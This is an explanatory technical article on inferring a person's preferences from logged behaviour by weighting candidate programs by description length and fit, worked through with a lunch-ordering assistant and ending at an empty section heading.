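# Inferring a user's preferences from observed behaviour with a complexity-weighted mixture of candidate programs

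## What is being inferred, and from what?

Preference inference uses a record of a person's behaviour to work out what they want. Economists, cognitive scientists and engineers of recommendation systems all work on it. One approach treats each possible explanation of the record as a computer program. A learner (any system that draws conclusions from data) starts with a large set of these programs and gives more weight to those that are short and those that predicted the record well. It then predicts or acts using the weighted mixture rather than a single program. This approach applies a 1960s theory of induction to a problem from a branch of machine learning that emerged some decades later.

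Suppose an automated assistant takes over ordering lunch for an office worker, the user. The user has ordered salad from Monday to Thursday and a burger on Friday every week, and the assistant has a log of these orders but not the reasons for them. In an ordinary week, copying the pattern will probably satisfy the user. But copying is not enough when the grill closes for a Friday, Monday is a public holiday, or a falafel stand opens across the street. The right order then depends on why the user chose those meals, and several explanations fit the log equally well.

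### The parts of the method

The log gives a partial view of the user's *policy*, a rule that maps each situation to the action the user takes or to a probability for each action. The situation might be just the weekday, or the weekday plus everything the user has eaten this month. The assistant sees only a finite list of actions that the policy produced.

A *candidate program* is a program considered as a hypothesis about the person. For the lunch log a learner might hold these four, among very many others:

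- Salad every day.
- Burger on Fridays, salad on other days.
- Burger after four salads in a row, otherwise salad.
- A table of every date in the log with that day's lunch beside it, and a coin toss for any date outside the table.

The *description length* of a program is its length in bits, which depends on the *reference language*, the programming language or grammar in which the learner measures it. The Friday rule is a very short program in a language with a built-in calendar, but without one the program must first define a seven-day cycle, and the rule that counts salads might well be shorter.

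The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, again in a fixed reference language. A year of the user's lunches has low Kolmogorov complexity, since a short loop prints the whole log. If the user had tossed a coin every day, the shortest program would almost certainly be little more than a print command and the log itself. Solomonoff (2013) draws the same contrast between a million ones in a row and a string with no pattern in *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, which summarises his own theory and dates largely from a 1984 workshop. He adds that nobody can ever know that a string has no pattern, because ten more minutes of looking might reveal one. A working learner therefore uses the lengths of the programs it actually has, and Kolmogorov complexity is used mostly in the theory.

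Before the learner processes the log, it gives each candidate a starting weight. Under a *simplicity prior*, that weight halves with every extra bit of description length. The halving comes from Solomonoff's construction, which feeds a general-purpose computer a string of coin tosses in place of a program. Each extra bit in a program halves the chance that the tosses will produce it. So "salad every day" starts with more weight than the Friday rule, and the table of dates, which gets longer with every week on record, starts with almost none.

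The *likelihood* of a candidate program is the probability it gave to the user's logged choices. "Salad every day" is wrong every Friday, and if the program allows no exceptions, the first burger reduces its likelihood to zero and permanently rules it out. This is too strict for a hypothesis about a person, so learners usually include a *noise rate*, the assumed probability that the person does something other than what the program predicts. The first burger can then be treated as a slip. The tenth Friday burger in a row is much harder to explain that way, though how quickly the evidence favours a program with a Friday exception depends on the noise rate and on how many bits the exception adds to the program.

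Each candidate's *posterior weight* is its prior weight multiplied by its likelihood, rescaled so that all the posterior weights sum to one. The *mixture* is the average of all the candidates' predictions, weighted by posterior weight. The table of dates fits the log perfectly, as does the Friday rule, but it is useless for predicting tomorrow. It gets a lower posterior weight than the Friday rule only because it is longer, which lowers its prior weight.

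### Behaviour programs and goal programs

The four candidates above are all *behaviour programs*, which means that each one computes a policy. A *goal program* instead computes a *utility function*, which scores outcomes by how much the person wants them. (A function that scores single steps instead of whole outcomes is usually called a *reward function*.) "Salad beats burger on every day of the week" is a goal program. "Salad beats burger until Friday, and then burger beats salad" is another, a few bits longer.

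Predicting a user's behaviour requires both a utility function, which scores the options, and a *planner*, which turns those scores into actions. The planner includes the person's biases and mistakes. If a user scores salad above burger, for example, their lunch order still depends on their planner. The simplest planner always picks the option with the highest score. A more realistic one picks it most of the time, acts on a false belief (such as that the canteen has no salad on Fridays), or gives in to the smell of the grill at the end of a long week.

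Once a goal program has a planner attached, the pair gives a probability for each lunch. From there the arithmetic is the same, with the pair's length and likelihood determining its posterior weight. A learner can keep both kinds of program in one mixture. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) does this, using "device" for a system described by its input-output rule and "agent" for a system described by the function it optimises. Two of its examples, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, show how the lengths of the two descriptions can compare. For a thermostat, "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as short as "keep the temperature near the setting". For the network that picks moves in AlphaGo, the go-playing program, describing the behaviour takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while the goal of winning at go takes one line.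 The lunch log seems similar to the thermostat case, because five days of regular eating are about as easy to describe as a habit as they are as a taste.

But the two kinds of program have different uses. A behaviour program predicts what the user will do on Friday if the assistant doesn't intervene, while a goal program helps work out which lunch would suit the user, including lunches that aren't in the log. The Friday rule doesn't cover falafel, but a goal program that scores lunches by how light and how filling they are can score it on the day the stand opens.

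A model can predict a user's choices without identifying the user's preferences. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit and regretting each cigarette. A model that predicts a cigarette tomorrow will almost always be right, but it may not have identified what this person values. The same problem could arise with a log of lunch orders that shows a burger on Fridays and salad on other days. A preference for burgers on Fridays combined with an error-free planner reproduces this log, and so does a preference for salad every day combined with a planner that gives in to temptation on Fridays. Under the first explanation, the assistant should order the burger on Friday, while under the second it would arguably help the user more by ordering salad. More weeks of the same pattern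 will not show which explanation is correct. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows more generally that there is no unique way to split a policy into a planning algorithm and a reward function, and that preferring simple splits does not solve the problem.

In economics, a *revealed preference* is one that an observer infers from a person's choices, and a *stated preference* is one that the person reports in words. In the log, the user's revealed preference is for burgers on Fridays, at least if we assume a faultless planner. If the user tells a colleague that they would like to give up meat altogether, that is a stated preference, and analysing the log more carefully will not make the two agree.

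### Why use behaviour, and why keep many programs?

The assistant could more or less work from a written list of what the user wants for lunch, but for most of what matters to people such a list is very hard to write. Sezener (2015), in *Inferring Human Values for Safe AGI Design*, starts from the observation that human values are too complex to formalise easily by hand. People also give incomplete answers to questions about hypothetical choices, and those answers don't always match what they later do. Records of behaviour, however, already exist in quantity. Evans and colleagues give the example of social networks, which use a person's past behaviour to select the stories, advertisements and possible contacts to show them.

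An assistant that only needs to copy the user can learn the user's policy without inferring goals. Inferring goals is useful because they still apply when circumstances change. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the reward function generally the most compact, robust and transferable description of a task, because a learner that has it can compute a new policy when the environment changes. When the grill is closed, for example, the assistant needs to know why the user wanted the burger. Sometimes the reward function is of interest in its own right, as in models of animal learning, or in poker, where a program can do better against weak human players if it learns how they value money and which hands they like.

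Inferring a person's goals also makes it possible to achieve them better than the person does. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, inferred the preferences of simulated agents that acted suboptimally, then computed policies that satisfied those preferences better than the agents' own policies did. In the lunch example, an assistant could find a better salad bar one street further on. Their method assumes that the agent acts nearly optimally, which is a strong assumption for choices like lunch.

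Keeping many programs instead of only the best one matters when programs that fit the past equally well make different predictions. The Friday rule and the rule that counts salads have both predicted every lunch so far, and they agree on an ordinary Friday. They disagree in a week when Monday is a public holiday. By that Friday the user has eaten only three salads since the last burger, so the counting rule predicts a fourth salad and the Friday rule predicts a burger. An assistant that had discarded the counting rule because it was two bits longer would order the burger with full confidence. An assistant that had kept both rules would give some probability to each meal, and what the user ate that Friday would shift a lot of weight from one rule to the other.

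The ambiguity is worse with goals. Ramachandran and Amir give a small artificial example in which an agent keeps choosing an action that leads to one of three places, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A reward function that gives any one of these places a high score explains the behaviour reasonably well. Ramachandran and Amir argue that when the posterior weights have several separate peaks like this, an average over all the reward functions represents the evidence better than the single most probable one. Similarly, Evans and colleagues found that people who were shown a few moves by a figure on its way to a restaurant offered a range of explanations, including that it gave in to temptation or simply wanted variety.

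### Where the idea came from

The weighting goes back to Ray Solomonoff. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), he treated induction as the extrapolation of a very long sequence of symbols and offered four models of how to do it. One of them uses Bayes' rule, with prior probabilities that depend on how long an input a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program) needs to produce the sequence. Solomonoff acknowledged that the paper contains few rigorous results. The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov reached similar conclusions independently in 1963 and 1964. According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Solomonoff's publications apparently received little attention until Kolmogorov began to refer to them in 1968, and the shortest description length is now named after Kolmogorov even though Solomonoff discovered it first.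 None of this work was about preferences specifically, since the sequence could represent anything.

The idea of inferring preferences came from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. (Ordinary reinforcement learning goes from a given reward function to a policy.) In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterised the set of all reward functions that make a given policy optimal. This set is inconveniently large. For example, a user who is indifferent between all lunches has no reason to depart from any pattern, so indifference fits a log of their choices as well as any other preference does. Ng and Russell therefore used heuristics to pick a reward function under which the observed policy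 outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible.

In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir replaced the single answer with a prior over reward functions and a likelihood for the observed actions, under which better actions are more probable but mistakes are possible. Indifference is then no longer an easy explanation, because an indifferent user would pick lunches at random and would be very unlikely to produce such a regular log. They also proved that the algorithm from 2000 is a special case of their approach. When the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, that algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a prior that favours rewards close to zero. Such a prior already favours simple reward functions, although nobody had measured their simplicity in bits.

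The forum post *Inferring Values from Imperfect Optimizers* describes an informal version of weighting candidates by simplicity, which plugs an unknown utility function into a clean optimiser and searches for the simplest one that best explains human behaviour. The post rejects this approach as naive. More formal proposals followed from 2015 on. Sezener's framework for estimating a person's values draws on both literatures. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2015) suggests Solomonoff's prior for utility functions, and the paper by Orseau and colleagues allows the same prior on behaviour rules and on goals.

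## How does the learner trade simplicity against fit?

A candidate program's posterior weight depends on its length and its fit to the record. Longer programs often fit better, but their length lowers their weight. Taking logarithms expresses both effects in bits, so the learner can calculate exactly how much better a longer program must fit to outweigh a shorter one.

### The cost formula

Let L be a program's description length in bits, and let P be its likelihood. Under a simplicity prior, Bayes' rule gives

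posterior weight = (2⁻ᴸ × P) ÷ Z

where Z is the sum of 2⁻ᴸ × P over all the candidates. Z is the same for every candidate, so it has no effect on their order. Taking the base-2 logarithm of 2⁻ᴸ × P and reversing the sign gives the candidate's total cost:

cost = L − log₂ P

A candidate that requires one bit fewer than another has twice its weight, and one that requires ten fewer has about a thousand times its weight.

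The second term is also a length. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, explains it with a sender and a receiver who agree on a code before the sender sees the data. To transmit the lunch log in as few bits as possible, the sender first transmits a program that gives a probability for each lunch, then whatever else the receiver needs to reconstruct the log. The best code for this second part uses about −log₂ p bits for an outcome with probability p. If the program gave a lunch probability 0.9, that lunch adds 0.15 bits. A lunch with probability 0.5 adds 1 bit, and one with probability 0.1 adds 3.32 bits. (Fractions of a bit make sense because the sender encodes the whole log at once.) These amounts add up to −log₂ P, so the second term also measures how badly the program predicted the log.

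Each extra bit of program must at least double the likelihood, or the program's weight in the mixture falls. A longer log makes this easier, because the learner counts the length of an extra clause only once, while the clause can improve the predictions every week. Simplicity therefore matters most when there is little data.

The formula also limits how long a useful program can be. The second term is never negative, so a program whose length alone exceeds the sum of both terms for the current best candidate cannot overtake it on the same data, however well it fits. *Few-Shot Bayesian Imitation Learning with Logical Program Policies* (Silver, Allen and colleagues, 2020) uses this limit to end a search. The system learns to play grid games from a few demonstrations and builds candidate policies from small programs, starting with the most probable under the prior. It can stop once the next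 small program's prior probability is below the prior times the likelihood of every policy it has kept.

### Minimum description length

Picking the candidate that gives the shortest total description is the original form of the *minimum description length* (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. The idea is that any regularity in data allows a shorter description, so the best explanation is the one that shortens the description most. Grünwald writes the quantity to minimise as L(H) + L(D|H), the length of the hypothesis plus the length of the data encoded with its help. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) defines this two-part code in the same way for neural networks, with the network's parameters in place of the program.

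Chris Wallace and David Boulton had published a similar method, minimum message length, ten years before Rissanen. *Introduction to minimum message length inference* (2022) calls the two parts of the message the assertion, which states the model, and the detail, which encodes the data using that model. According to Grünwald, the two schools design their codes differently. Wallace's codes minimise the expected length of the message under a subjective prior, while Rissanen's minimise the worst-case excess length over the best code in hindsight. In practice the results are often similar.

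Both schools use restricted languages in which they can compute the lengths. An idealised version allows any program and uses Kolmogorov complexity for the first term, which makes the minimum impossible to compute in general. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Vitányi and Li, 2008) derives this version from Bayes' rule and gives a condition for using it. Roughly, the data must look random relative to every hypothesis under consideration, and the hypotheses must look random relative to the prior. A year of the lunch log would break this condition for "always salad". That program treats each burger as a random slip, but the burgers all fall on Fridays, so a sender could describe them in far fewer bits than −log₂ P.

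A Bayesian usually reads the prior weight 2⁻ᴸ as a degree of belief that the program is correct. Grünwald rejects this reading for MDL, arguing that preferring simple models when data is scarce is a strategy, which can be clever or stupid but not true or false. His reading suits models of people, since presumably nobody thinks that a person actually runs one of the candidate programs. Under his reading, a high weight means only that the program gives a much shorter description of the log than its rivals do.

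The strategy protects against *overfitting*, which means fitting the chance details of a particular record along with its pattern. In Grünwald's standard example, there is always a polynomial of degree n − 1 that passes through all n scattered points, but it typically predicts new points very badly. Yang and colleagues looked for a link between complexity and overfitting in image classifiers. They had each network predict successive blocks of training labels after training only on the earlier blocks, and measured its complexity by how many more bits this took than encoding all the labels with the finished network. On two standard image collections, this measure had correlations above 0.9 with the gap between training and test performance. That is good evidence that complexity in this sense goes with overfitting, but it does not show how well the method works on human choices.

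### The lunch log in numbers

Suppose the log covers two weeks, with eight salads and two Friday burgers. The assistant considers four behaviour programs, with lengths chosen for illustration:

- a coin flip, which gives each meal probability 0.5 (3 bits);
- "always salad" (5 bits);
- the Friday rule (12 bits);
- the table of dates, or lookup table (5 bits plus one bit for each day in the log).

With a noise rate of 0.1, "always salad" assigns probability 0.9 to salad and 0.1 to a burger. The eight choices it predicts correctly take 0.152 bits each to encode and the two it misses take 3.32 bits each, for 7.9 bits in all. The program itself is 5 bits long, so the total is 12.9 bits. The Friday rule is right on all ten days, so encoding the choices takes only 1.5 bits, but the program is 12 bits long, which brings the total to 13.5 bits.

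| Candidate program | Length after 10 days | Bits for the choices | Cost after 10 days | Weight | Cost after 20 days | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 3 | 10.0 | 13.0 | 0.35 | 23.0 | 0.004 |
| Always salad | 5 | 7.9 | 12.9 | 0.38 | 20.7 | 0.02 |
| Friday rule | 12 | 1.5 | 13.5 | 0.24 | 15.0 | 0.98 |
| Lookup table | 15 | 1.5 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 28.0 | 0.0001 |

After two weeks, the top three candidates are within 0.7 bits of each other. The assistant has seen a perfect weekly pattern twice but still gives the Friday rule only about a quarter of the weight, because two burgers in ten days are not enough evidence to make up for the seven extra bits.

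Each Friday burger favours the Friday rule over "always salad" by log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.1), or 3.17 bits. The two programs make the same predictions from Monday to Thursday, so only Fridays affect the comparison. The Friday rule needs seven bits to overtake "always salad". Two Fridays give 6.3 and three give 9.5, so it overtakes on the third Friday, when its weight rises from 0.37 to 0.80. By the end of the fourth week its weight is 0.98.

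The lookup table never catches up. For the first six days it is shorter than the Friday rule, since a table with six entries takes 11 bits. But it grows by a bit a day, and from the eighth day on it is longer. It is also behind the coin flip from the start. Both use one bit a day, the coin flip to encode the choices and the table to store them, but the table also starts with a longer program and has a small penalty for noise.

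There are 1,024 possible ten-day logs of salads and burgers, and each has its own table, all of the same length. The table that fits is easy to find once the log is known, but nothing distinguished it from the others beforehand. The ten bits in its description length cancel the advantage it would otherwise get from being chosen to match the log.

### Averaging against picking the best program

At the end of the second week, what should the assistant predict for the next Friday? The program with the lowest cost is "always salad", which gives a burger probability 0.10. The mixture's forecast is much higher:

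0.35 × 0.5 + 0.38 × 0.1 + 0.24 × 0.9 + 0.03 × 0.5 ≈ 0.44

The forecasts differ this much even though "always salad" leads the Friday rule by less than a bit.

After four more salads, the mixture's forecast on Thursday night is a 0.41 probability of a burger. If the user then has a burger, encoding that choice takes 3.32 bits with the single-program forecast and 1.27 with the mixture's. If the user has salad, it takes 0.15 bits with the single-program forecast and 0.77 with the mixture's. The mixture can therefore do worse on a particular day, but over the whole record its code is never longer than the two-part code for the best single program. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) gives a short proof. The two-part code uses only the largest of the products 2⁻ᴸ × P, while the mixture's code uses their sum, and a sum of non-negative numbers is at least as large as its largest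 term. The same inequality leads to bounds on the mixture's total prediction error.

For the lunch log, the saving equals −log₂ of the leading program's posterior weight. After 10 days the leader has weight 0.38, and the mixture encodes the log in 11.5 bits instead of 12.9. After 20 days the leader has weight 0.98 and the saving is only 0.03 bits. By then the Friday forecasts are also close, at 0.90 from the Friday rule alone and 0.88 from the mixture. Averaging matters mainly when there is little evidence. That may be most of the time for a learner that watches people, because their circumstances keep changing.

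*Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression* (2025) notes that when the task is to name a single program, both approaches select the one with the highest posterior weight. There can be good reasons to want a single program. Grünwald gives the example of biologists reconstructing an evolutionary tree, where a mixture of several quite different trees is almost impossible to interpret. Someone checking what an assistant had concluded about them would probably have the same difficulty with a mixture of several thousand programs describing their lunch preferences.

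Silver and colleagues tried averaging in their grid games. Their system mixes the 25 best-scoring policies and takes the action that is most probable under the mixture. They report only modest gains over using the single best policy. This is not too surprising when the learner needs only an action. In the lunch example, salad is the likelier meal on the third Friday under both forecasts, so an assistant that orders the likelier meal would order salad either way.

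### When the noise rate is wrong

All these numbers depend on the assumed noise rate of 0.1. When one program predicts a choice correctly and another gets it wrong, the first gains log₂((1 − ε) ÷ ε) bits on the second, where ε is the noise rate. The gain is 6.63 bits at a noise rate of 0.01, 3.17 bits at 0.1 and 0.58 bits at 0.4. At 0.5 it is zero, because every program then gives each choice a probability of one half, so the log provides no evidence for one program over another.

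If the noise rate is too low, the learner draws conclusions from too little evidence. At 0.01 the Friday rule already leads after two weeks, with a weight of 0.59, but this helps only because the user in the example never departs from the pattern. Suppose instead that the user has a burger one Tuesday for a colleague's birthday, and that adding "and a burger on that Tuesday" to the Friday rule takes five bits. At a noise rate of 0.1 the addition saves only 3.17 bits, so the learner favours the shorter program and treats the burger as a slip. At 0.01 it saves 6.63 bits, so the learner favours the longer program. The learner will then overfit by adding an exception for each accident. It will also be overconfident, since every rule gives probability 0.99 to whatever it predicts.

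A rate that is too high makes the learner slow. At 0.4, the Friday rule needs twelve Friday burgers to overtake "always salad", which takes nearly three months even if the user follows the rule every week. After four weeks, its weight is only about 0.03. Even once the rule leads, it gives a burger on Friday a probability of only 0.6, because the program includes a 40 per cent chance each day that the user departs from the rule.

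### Learning the noise rate

The learner can avoid choosing a rate by treating it as another unknown. It puts a uniform prior on all noise rates from 0 to 1 and averages each program's likelihood over them. If k of T choices fit the program, the likelihood at noise rate ε is (1 − ε)ᵏ × εᵀ⁻ᵏ. Integrating this over ε gives

likelihood = 1 ÷ ((T + 1) × C(T, k))

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the T days fit. The formula has a simple reading. The number of fitting days can be anything from 0 to T, and each of these T + 1 possibilities gets the same probability. Each possibility then divides its share equally among all the arrangements of fitting and non-fitting days. Orseau and colleagues use this likelihood for goals in their agent-and-device model, with extra factors when there are more than two actions.

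After 10 days, "always salad" fits eight choices, so its likelihood is 1 ÷ (11 × 45), or 1 in 495. That takes 8.95 bits and brings its total to 14.0 bits. The Friday rule fits all ten choices, so its likelihood is 1 in 11, which takes 3.46 bits and brings its total to 15.5. The coin flip has no noise rate to learn and its total stays at 13.0, so it now has the largest weight, 0.58, compared with 0.30 for "always salad" and 0.11 for the Friday rule. After 20 days, the totals are 23.0 bits for the coin flip, 21.6 for "always salad" and 16.4 for the Friday rule, which now has a weight of 0.96.

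The rules do worse at first because the learner now has to work out from the log how reliable they are as well as whether they are right. With a uniform prior on reliability, a program that has predicted k of T choices correctly has a predicted chance of (k + 1) ÷ (T + 2) of fitting the next one. Grünwald traces this formula to Laplace and explains it as adding two imaginary observations to the record, one hit and one miss. The Friday rule starts with a 0.5 chance of being right and reaches 0.92 after ten correct predictions. "Always salad", which misses two of the ten, ends at 0.75.

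*Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) gives the usual approximation for how many extra bits it takes to learn a parameter such as the noise rate. Each free parameter adds about ½ log₂ n bits for n observations, plus a constant, compared with knowing the best value in hindsight. "Always salad" comes close to this figure. Its best fixed noise rate, 0.2, would have encoded the ten choices in 7.2 bits. Learning the rate added 1.7 bits, and ½ log₂ 10 is also about 1.7. The Friday rule's best rate is exactly zero, at the edge of the range, where the approximation does not hold, and learning the rate adds the full 3.5 bits.

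With only ten days of data, the choice of a uniform prior affects the result. Grünwald also describes a prior that adds half an imaginary observation of each kind instead of a whole one. Under this prior, the Friday rule takes 14.5 bits after 10 days instead of 15.5, and it is only a quarter of a bit behind "always salad". The range matters too, because a uniform prior from 0 to 1 gives half its weight to noise rates above 0.5, at which "always salad" in effect predicts burgers. If the learner allows only rates up to 0.5, "always salad" takes 13.0 bits and ties with the coin flip. So the coin flip's lead after two weeks is very weak evidence about the user. The Friday rule's lead after four weeks is far more secure, because no such adjustment comes near the five bits separating it from "always salad".

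A learned noise rate can also lead the learner to treat a missed pattern as noise. "Always salad" settles on a rate of about 0.2, which matches the one burger in every five lunches but makes a burger as likely on Tuesday as on Friday. In the long run, this program needs about 0.72 bits a day to encode the lunches, while the Friday rule needs a daily amount that shrinks towards zero. The Friday rule therefore eventually has the lower total, but the learner can detect a missed pattern this way only if a program that captures it is among the candidates.

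### Putting a weight on the likelihood

Some learners also multiply the second term of the cost by a number, usually written η or β:

cost = L − η × log₂ P

This is the same as raising the likelihood to the power η, which is called *tempering*, and 1 ÷ η is the *temperature*. Ordinary Bayesian updating has η = 1. At η = ½, a program one bit longer must raise the likelihood fourfold instead of twofold to keep the same weight. Ten days of the lunch log then count as five, and the Friday rule overtakes "always salad" on the fifth Friday. At η = 2, the ten days count as twenty, as if the assistant had read the log twice and treated the second reading as new evidence.

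Tempering and a higher noise rate both slow the learner down, but they affect its predictions differently. Each Friday burger favours the Friday rule over "always salad" by 1.58 bits, whether the noise rate is 0.25 with no tempering or 0.1 with η = ½. The rule therefore takes the lead on the fifth Friday in both cases, but it gives the next Friday burger probability 0.75 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. Tempering is suitable when the noise rate in the programs seems right but each day may not be a separate piece of evidence. For instance, if the user had bought a prepaid card for twenty salads, a month of salads would reflect one decision, and counting it as twenty would make the assistant far too confident.

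Every candidate may also be wrong, which is a more general reason for caution. Grünwald and Roos report that unmodified MDL and Bayesian methods can both perform poorly when this happens. Grünwald mentions a case he found with John Langford in which a version of MDL for classification keeps choosing an overly complex model however much data it receives. This version makes no probabilistic assumptions about noise, so the result does not apply directly to a learner with an explicit noise rate. Earlier modifications of MDL avoid the defect, but Grünwald notes that they no longer have a natural interpretation as codes. Tempering also loses this interpretation. When η is below 1, the tempered likelihoods of all possible logs add up to more than one, so the second term is no longer the length of any real message.

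A related result holds even when one of the candidates is correct. Grünwald and Roos use a measure of complexity in which the likelihood is raised to a power η. If η is below 1 and this complexity grows more slowly than the amount of data, the selected model is guaranteed to approach the true one as data accumulates. Slower growth is not enough when η is exactly 1, which Grünwald and Roos call ironic because that value would fit the original idea of MDL best.

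Research on how people and animals choose strategies uses a similar weight, but applies it to reward instead of fit. In *Program-Based Strategy Induction for Reinforcement Learning*, Correa, Griffiths and Daw (2024) search for short programs that play a gambling task with two options whose payoffs are unknown. They score each program by its log prior probability plus β times its average reward. Raising β shifts the preference from simple programs to effective ones. One simple program repeats a choice after a win and switches after a loss, while a longer and much more effective one keeps a running tally of the evidence for each option. The score therefore measures whether a strategy is worth its length to someone playing the game. A learner watching the player needs to replace reward with the likelihood of the observed choices.

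Bayes' rule sets η to 1, so a learner that tempers has to choose η another way. One reasonable way is to run the mixture through the log at several values of η, predicting each lunch from only the earlier ones, and keep the value with the lowest total prediction loss. This test would be nearly worthless with ten lunches, but a year of them would probably be enough to show whether the days count as separate evidence.

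## What does the simplicity prior guarantee, and whose simplicity is it?

Weighting programs by length and fit guarantees a limit on the mixture's total *log loss*, the number of bits needed to encode the observed behaviour using its forecasts. However long the record, this loss exceeds the true program's by at most the true program's description length. But real people often break the conditions of this guarantee, and the description length depends on the language chosen for writing the programs.

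### The bound on total error

Let M be the probability that the mixture gives to a whole record, and let P be the probability that one candidate of length L gives to the same record. As in the comparison of code lengths, M is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which is 2⁻ᴸ × P, so

M ≥ 2⁻ᴸ × P

Taking −log₂ of both sides gives

−log₂ M ≤ −log₂ P + L

(The weights 2⁻ᴸ must add up to at most one, which they do if no program is the opening part of another.) The first line means that the mixture *dominates* each candidate, so its probability for a record is never less than a fixed fraction of the candidate's. Hutter says in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* that proving his error bounds requires only this property of the mixture.

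In the lunch log, the Friday rule is 12 bits long, so the mixture's code for the log can be at most 12 bits longer than a code based on the Friday rule's forecasts alone. The excess is about 10 bits after 10 days and just under 12 bits after 20. The same proof works from any later day, with the posterior weight in place of the prior weight. After 20 days the Friday rule's posterior weight is 0.98, so the excess can grow by at most another 0.03 bits, however long the log runs.

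Neither line requires the candidate to be true. The bound holds for every candidate and every possible record, so the mixture never predicts much worse than whichever program turns out to predict best. Only claims about how close the mixture comes to the person's actual probabilities require the candidate to be true.

Solomonoff proved a bound of that kind for squared error. He considered a source that produces a binary sequence according to some computable probabilistic rule. At each step, take the difference between the source's probability of a 1 and the mixture's, and square it. The expected total of these squares, over the whole sequence, is less than −½ ln w, where w is the weight that the mixture gives to the source. As Solomonoff, in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, explains, −ln w is approximately K ln 2, where K is the source's Kolmogorov complexity. The limit is therefore

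½ × K × ln 2 ≈ 0.35 × K

Hutter obtains the same constant from the log-loss bound. At each step, twice the squared difference is at most the expected extra log loss in nats (1 bit is ln 2 nats). Summed over all steps, the squared differences are therefore at most half of K ln 2. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a limit of K ln 2, which is twice as large because it adds the squared differences for both symbols, and these are equal when there are only two symbols.

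Solomonoff also proved a version for questions and answers, which is closer to the lunch problem. The learner sees question-answer pairs and gives probabilities for the answer to a new question. If a program of k bits produced the answers, the expected squared errors, summed over every symbol of every answer, total less than k ln 2. If the question is a situation and the answer is the person's action, that program is a policy, and the learner does not need to predict which situations will come up.

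### What a 1,000-bit habit costs

Suppose the user's lunches depend on the weather, the workload, the company and the menu, and that the shortest program for all this is 1,000 bits long. The mixture can then lose up to 1,000 bits more than a predictor that already knew the program, and its squared errors can add up to about 347. At five lunches a week, the forecast could be off by 0.5 on nearly 1,400 lunches, which is over five years, or by 0.1 on about 35,000 lunches, which is more than 130 years. These are upper limits, and a learner may do much better.

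If the habit involves no chance, the mixture loses more than one bit each time it gives the actual lunch a probability below one half, so the 1,000-bit limit allows this at most 1,000 times. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a limit of this kind rules nothing out when the shortest program is longer than the record. A year contains about 260 working lunches, so the limit alone would not stop the assistant from being wrong about all of them.

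The mixture's total log loss never exceeds any single candidate's log loss plus that candidate's length in bits, so shorter candidates usually give a tighter bound. If a 12-bit rule predicts most of the user's lunches, the mixture will predict nearly as well as that rule within a few weeks, even though the full habit is far more complicated. Learning the remaining details may take years, but each affects only a few lunches.

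For a habit with some randomness, Hutter counts wrong guesses. He compares the mixture with an informed predictor that knows the true probabilities, and each of them guesses an option with the probability it assigns to that option. If the informed predictor expects to make E errors, the mixture makes fewer than

H + √(2 × E × H)

additional errors, where H is at most about L ln 2, or 693 for the 1,000-bit habit. A user who departs from the habit one day in ten will catch out the informed predictor on 18 per cent of days. Over 10,000 lunches, which is nearly forty years of work, that comes to 1,800 errors, and the mixture could make up to about 2,270 more. Over a million lunches the informed predictor makes 180,000 errors and the mixture at most 9 per cent more. The theorem does show that the ratio of the two error counts approaches one when the informed predictor keeps making errors. For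 a complicated habit, though, the limit gets close to one only on records much longer than a life.

### What the bound assumes about the person

The mixture gets close to the person's own probabilities only if the person's policy is among the learner's candidates, a condition called *realizability*. This condition is mild if the candidates include every computable policy, because it then requires only that some program, however long, gives the person's probabilities. Candidates drawn from a small grammar are much more likely to violate it. The log must also record whatever the person responds to. If the person orders soup when it rains but the log doesn't include the weather, the best available program can only treat the order as random.

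The policy must also cover the person's whole record, including any changes. Solomonoff gives the example of a system that answers many algebra questions until its errors are small, and is then asked about linguistics. Nobody would expect its errors to stay small. The theorem still holds because k, the length of the program that produces all the answers, jumps when the subject changes.

The mixture can also learn a change in the user's habits. If the user gives up meat on day 300, the correct program becomes the Friday rule until day 300 and "always salad" afterwards, which needs about 8 extra bits for the date and perhaps 5 for the new rule. Each Friday salad favours this program over the plain Friday rule by 3.17 bits, so it becomes the more probable of the two on the fifth Friday after the change. A single change like this adds only about 13 bits to the limit on total error. But if the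 user's habits change every 100 days and each change adds 20 bits, the limit grows by 0.2 bits a day and no longer guarantees that the average error shrinks to zero.

The last condition is the easiest to overlook when the learner is an assistant. The bound limits the total error over the situations that occurred. It does not separately limit the error in situations that could have occurred, including those the assistant is about to bring about. The Friday rule and the rule that counts salads make the same forecasts in every ordinary week. If the counting rule is two bits longer, the Friday rule starts with four times its weight and still has four times its weight after ten years of ordinary weeks. When the first public holiday falls on a Monday, the relative weight of the two forecasts comes entirely from the prior. Once the assistant has taken over the ordering, the log may become useless,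 because it then records the assistant's choices instead of the user's.

### When no candidate is right

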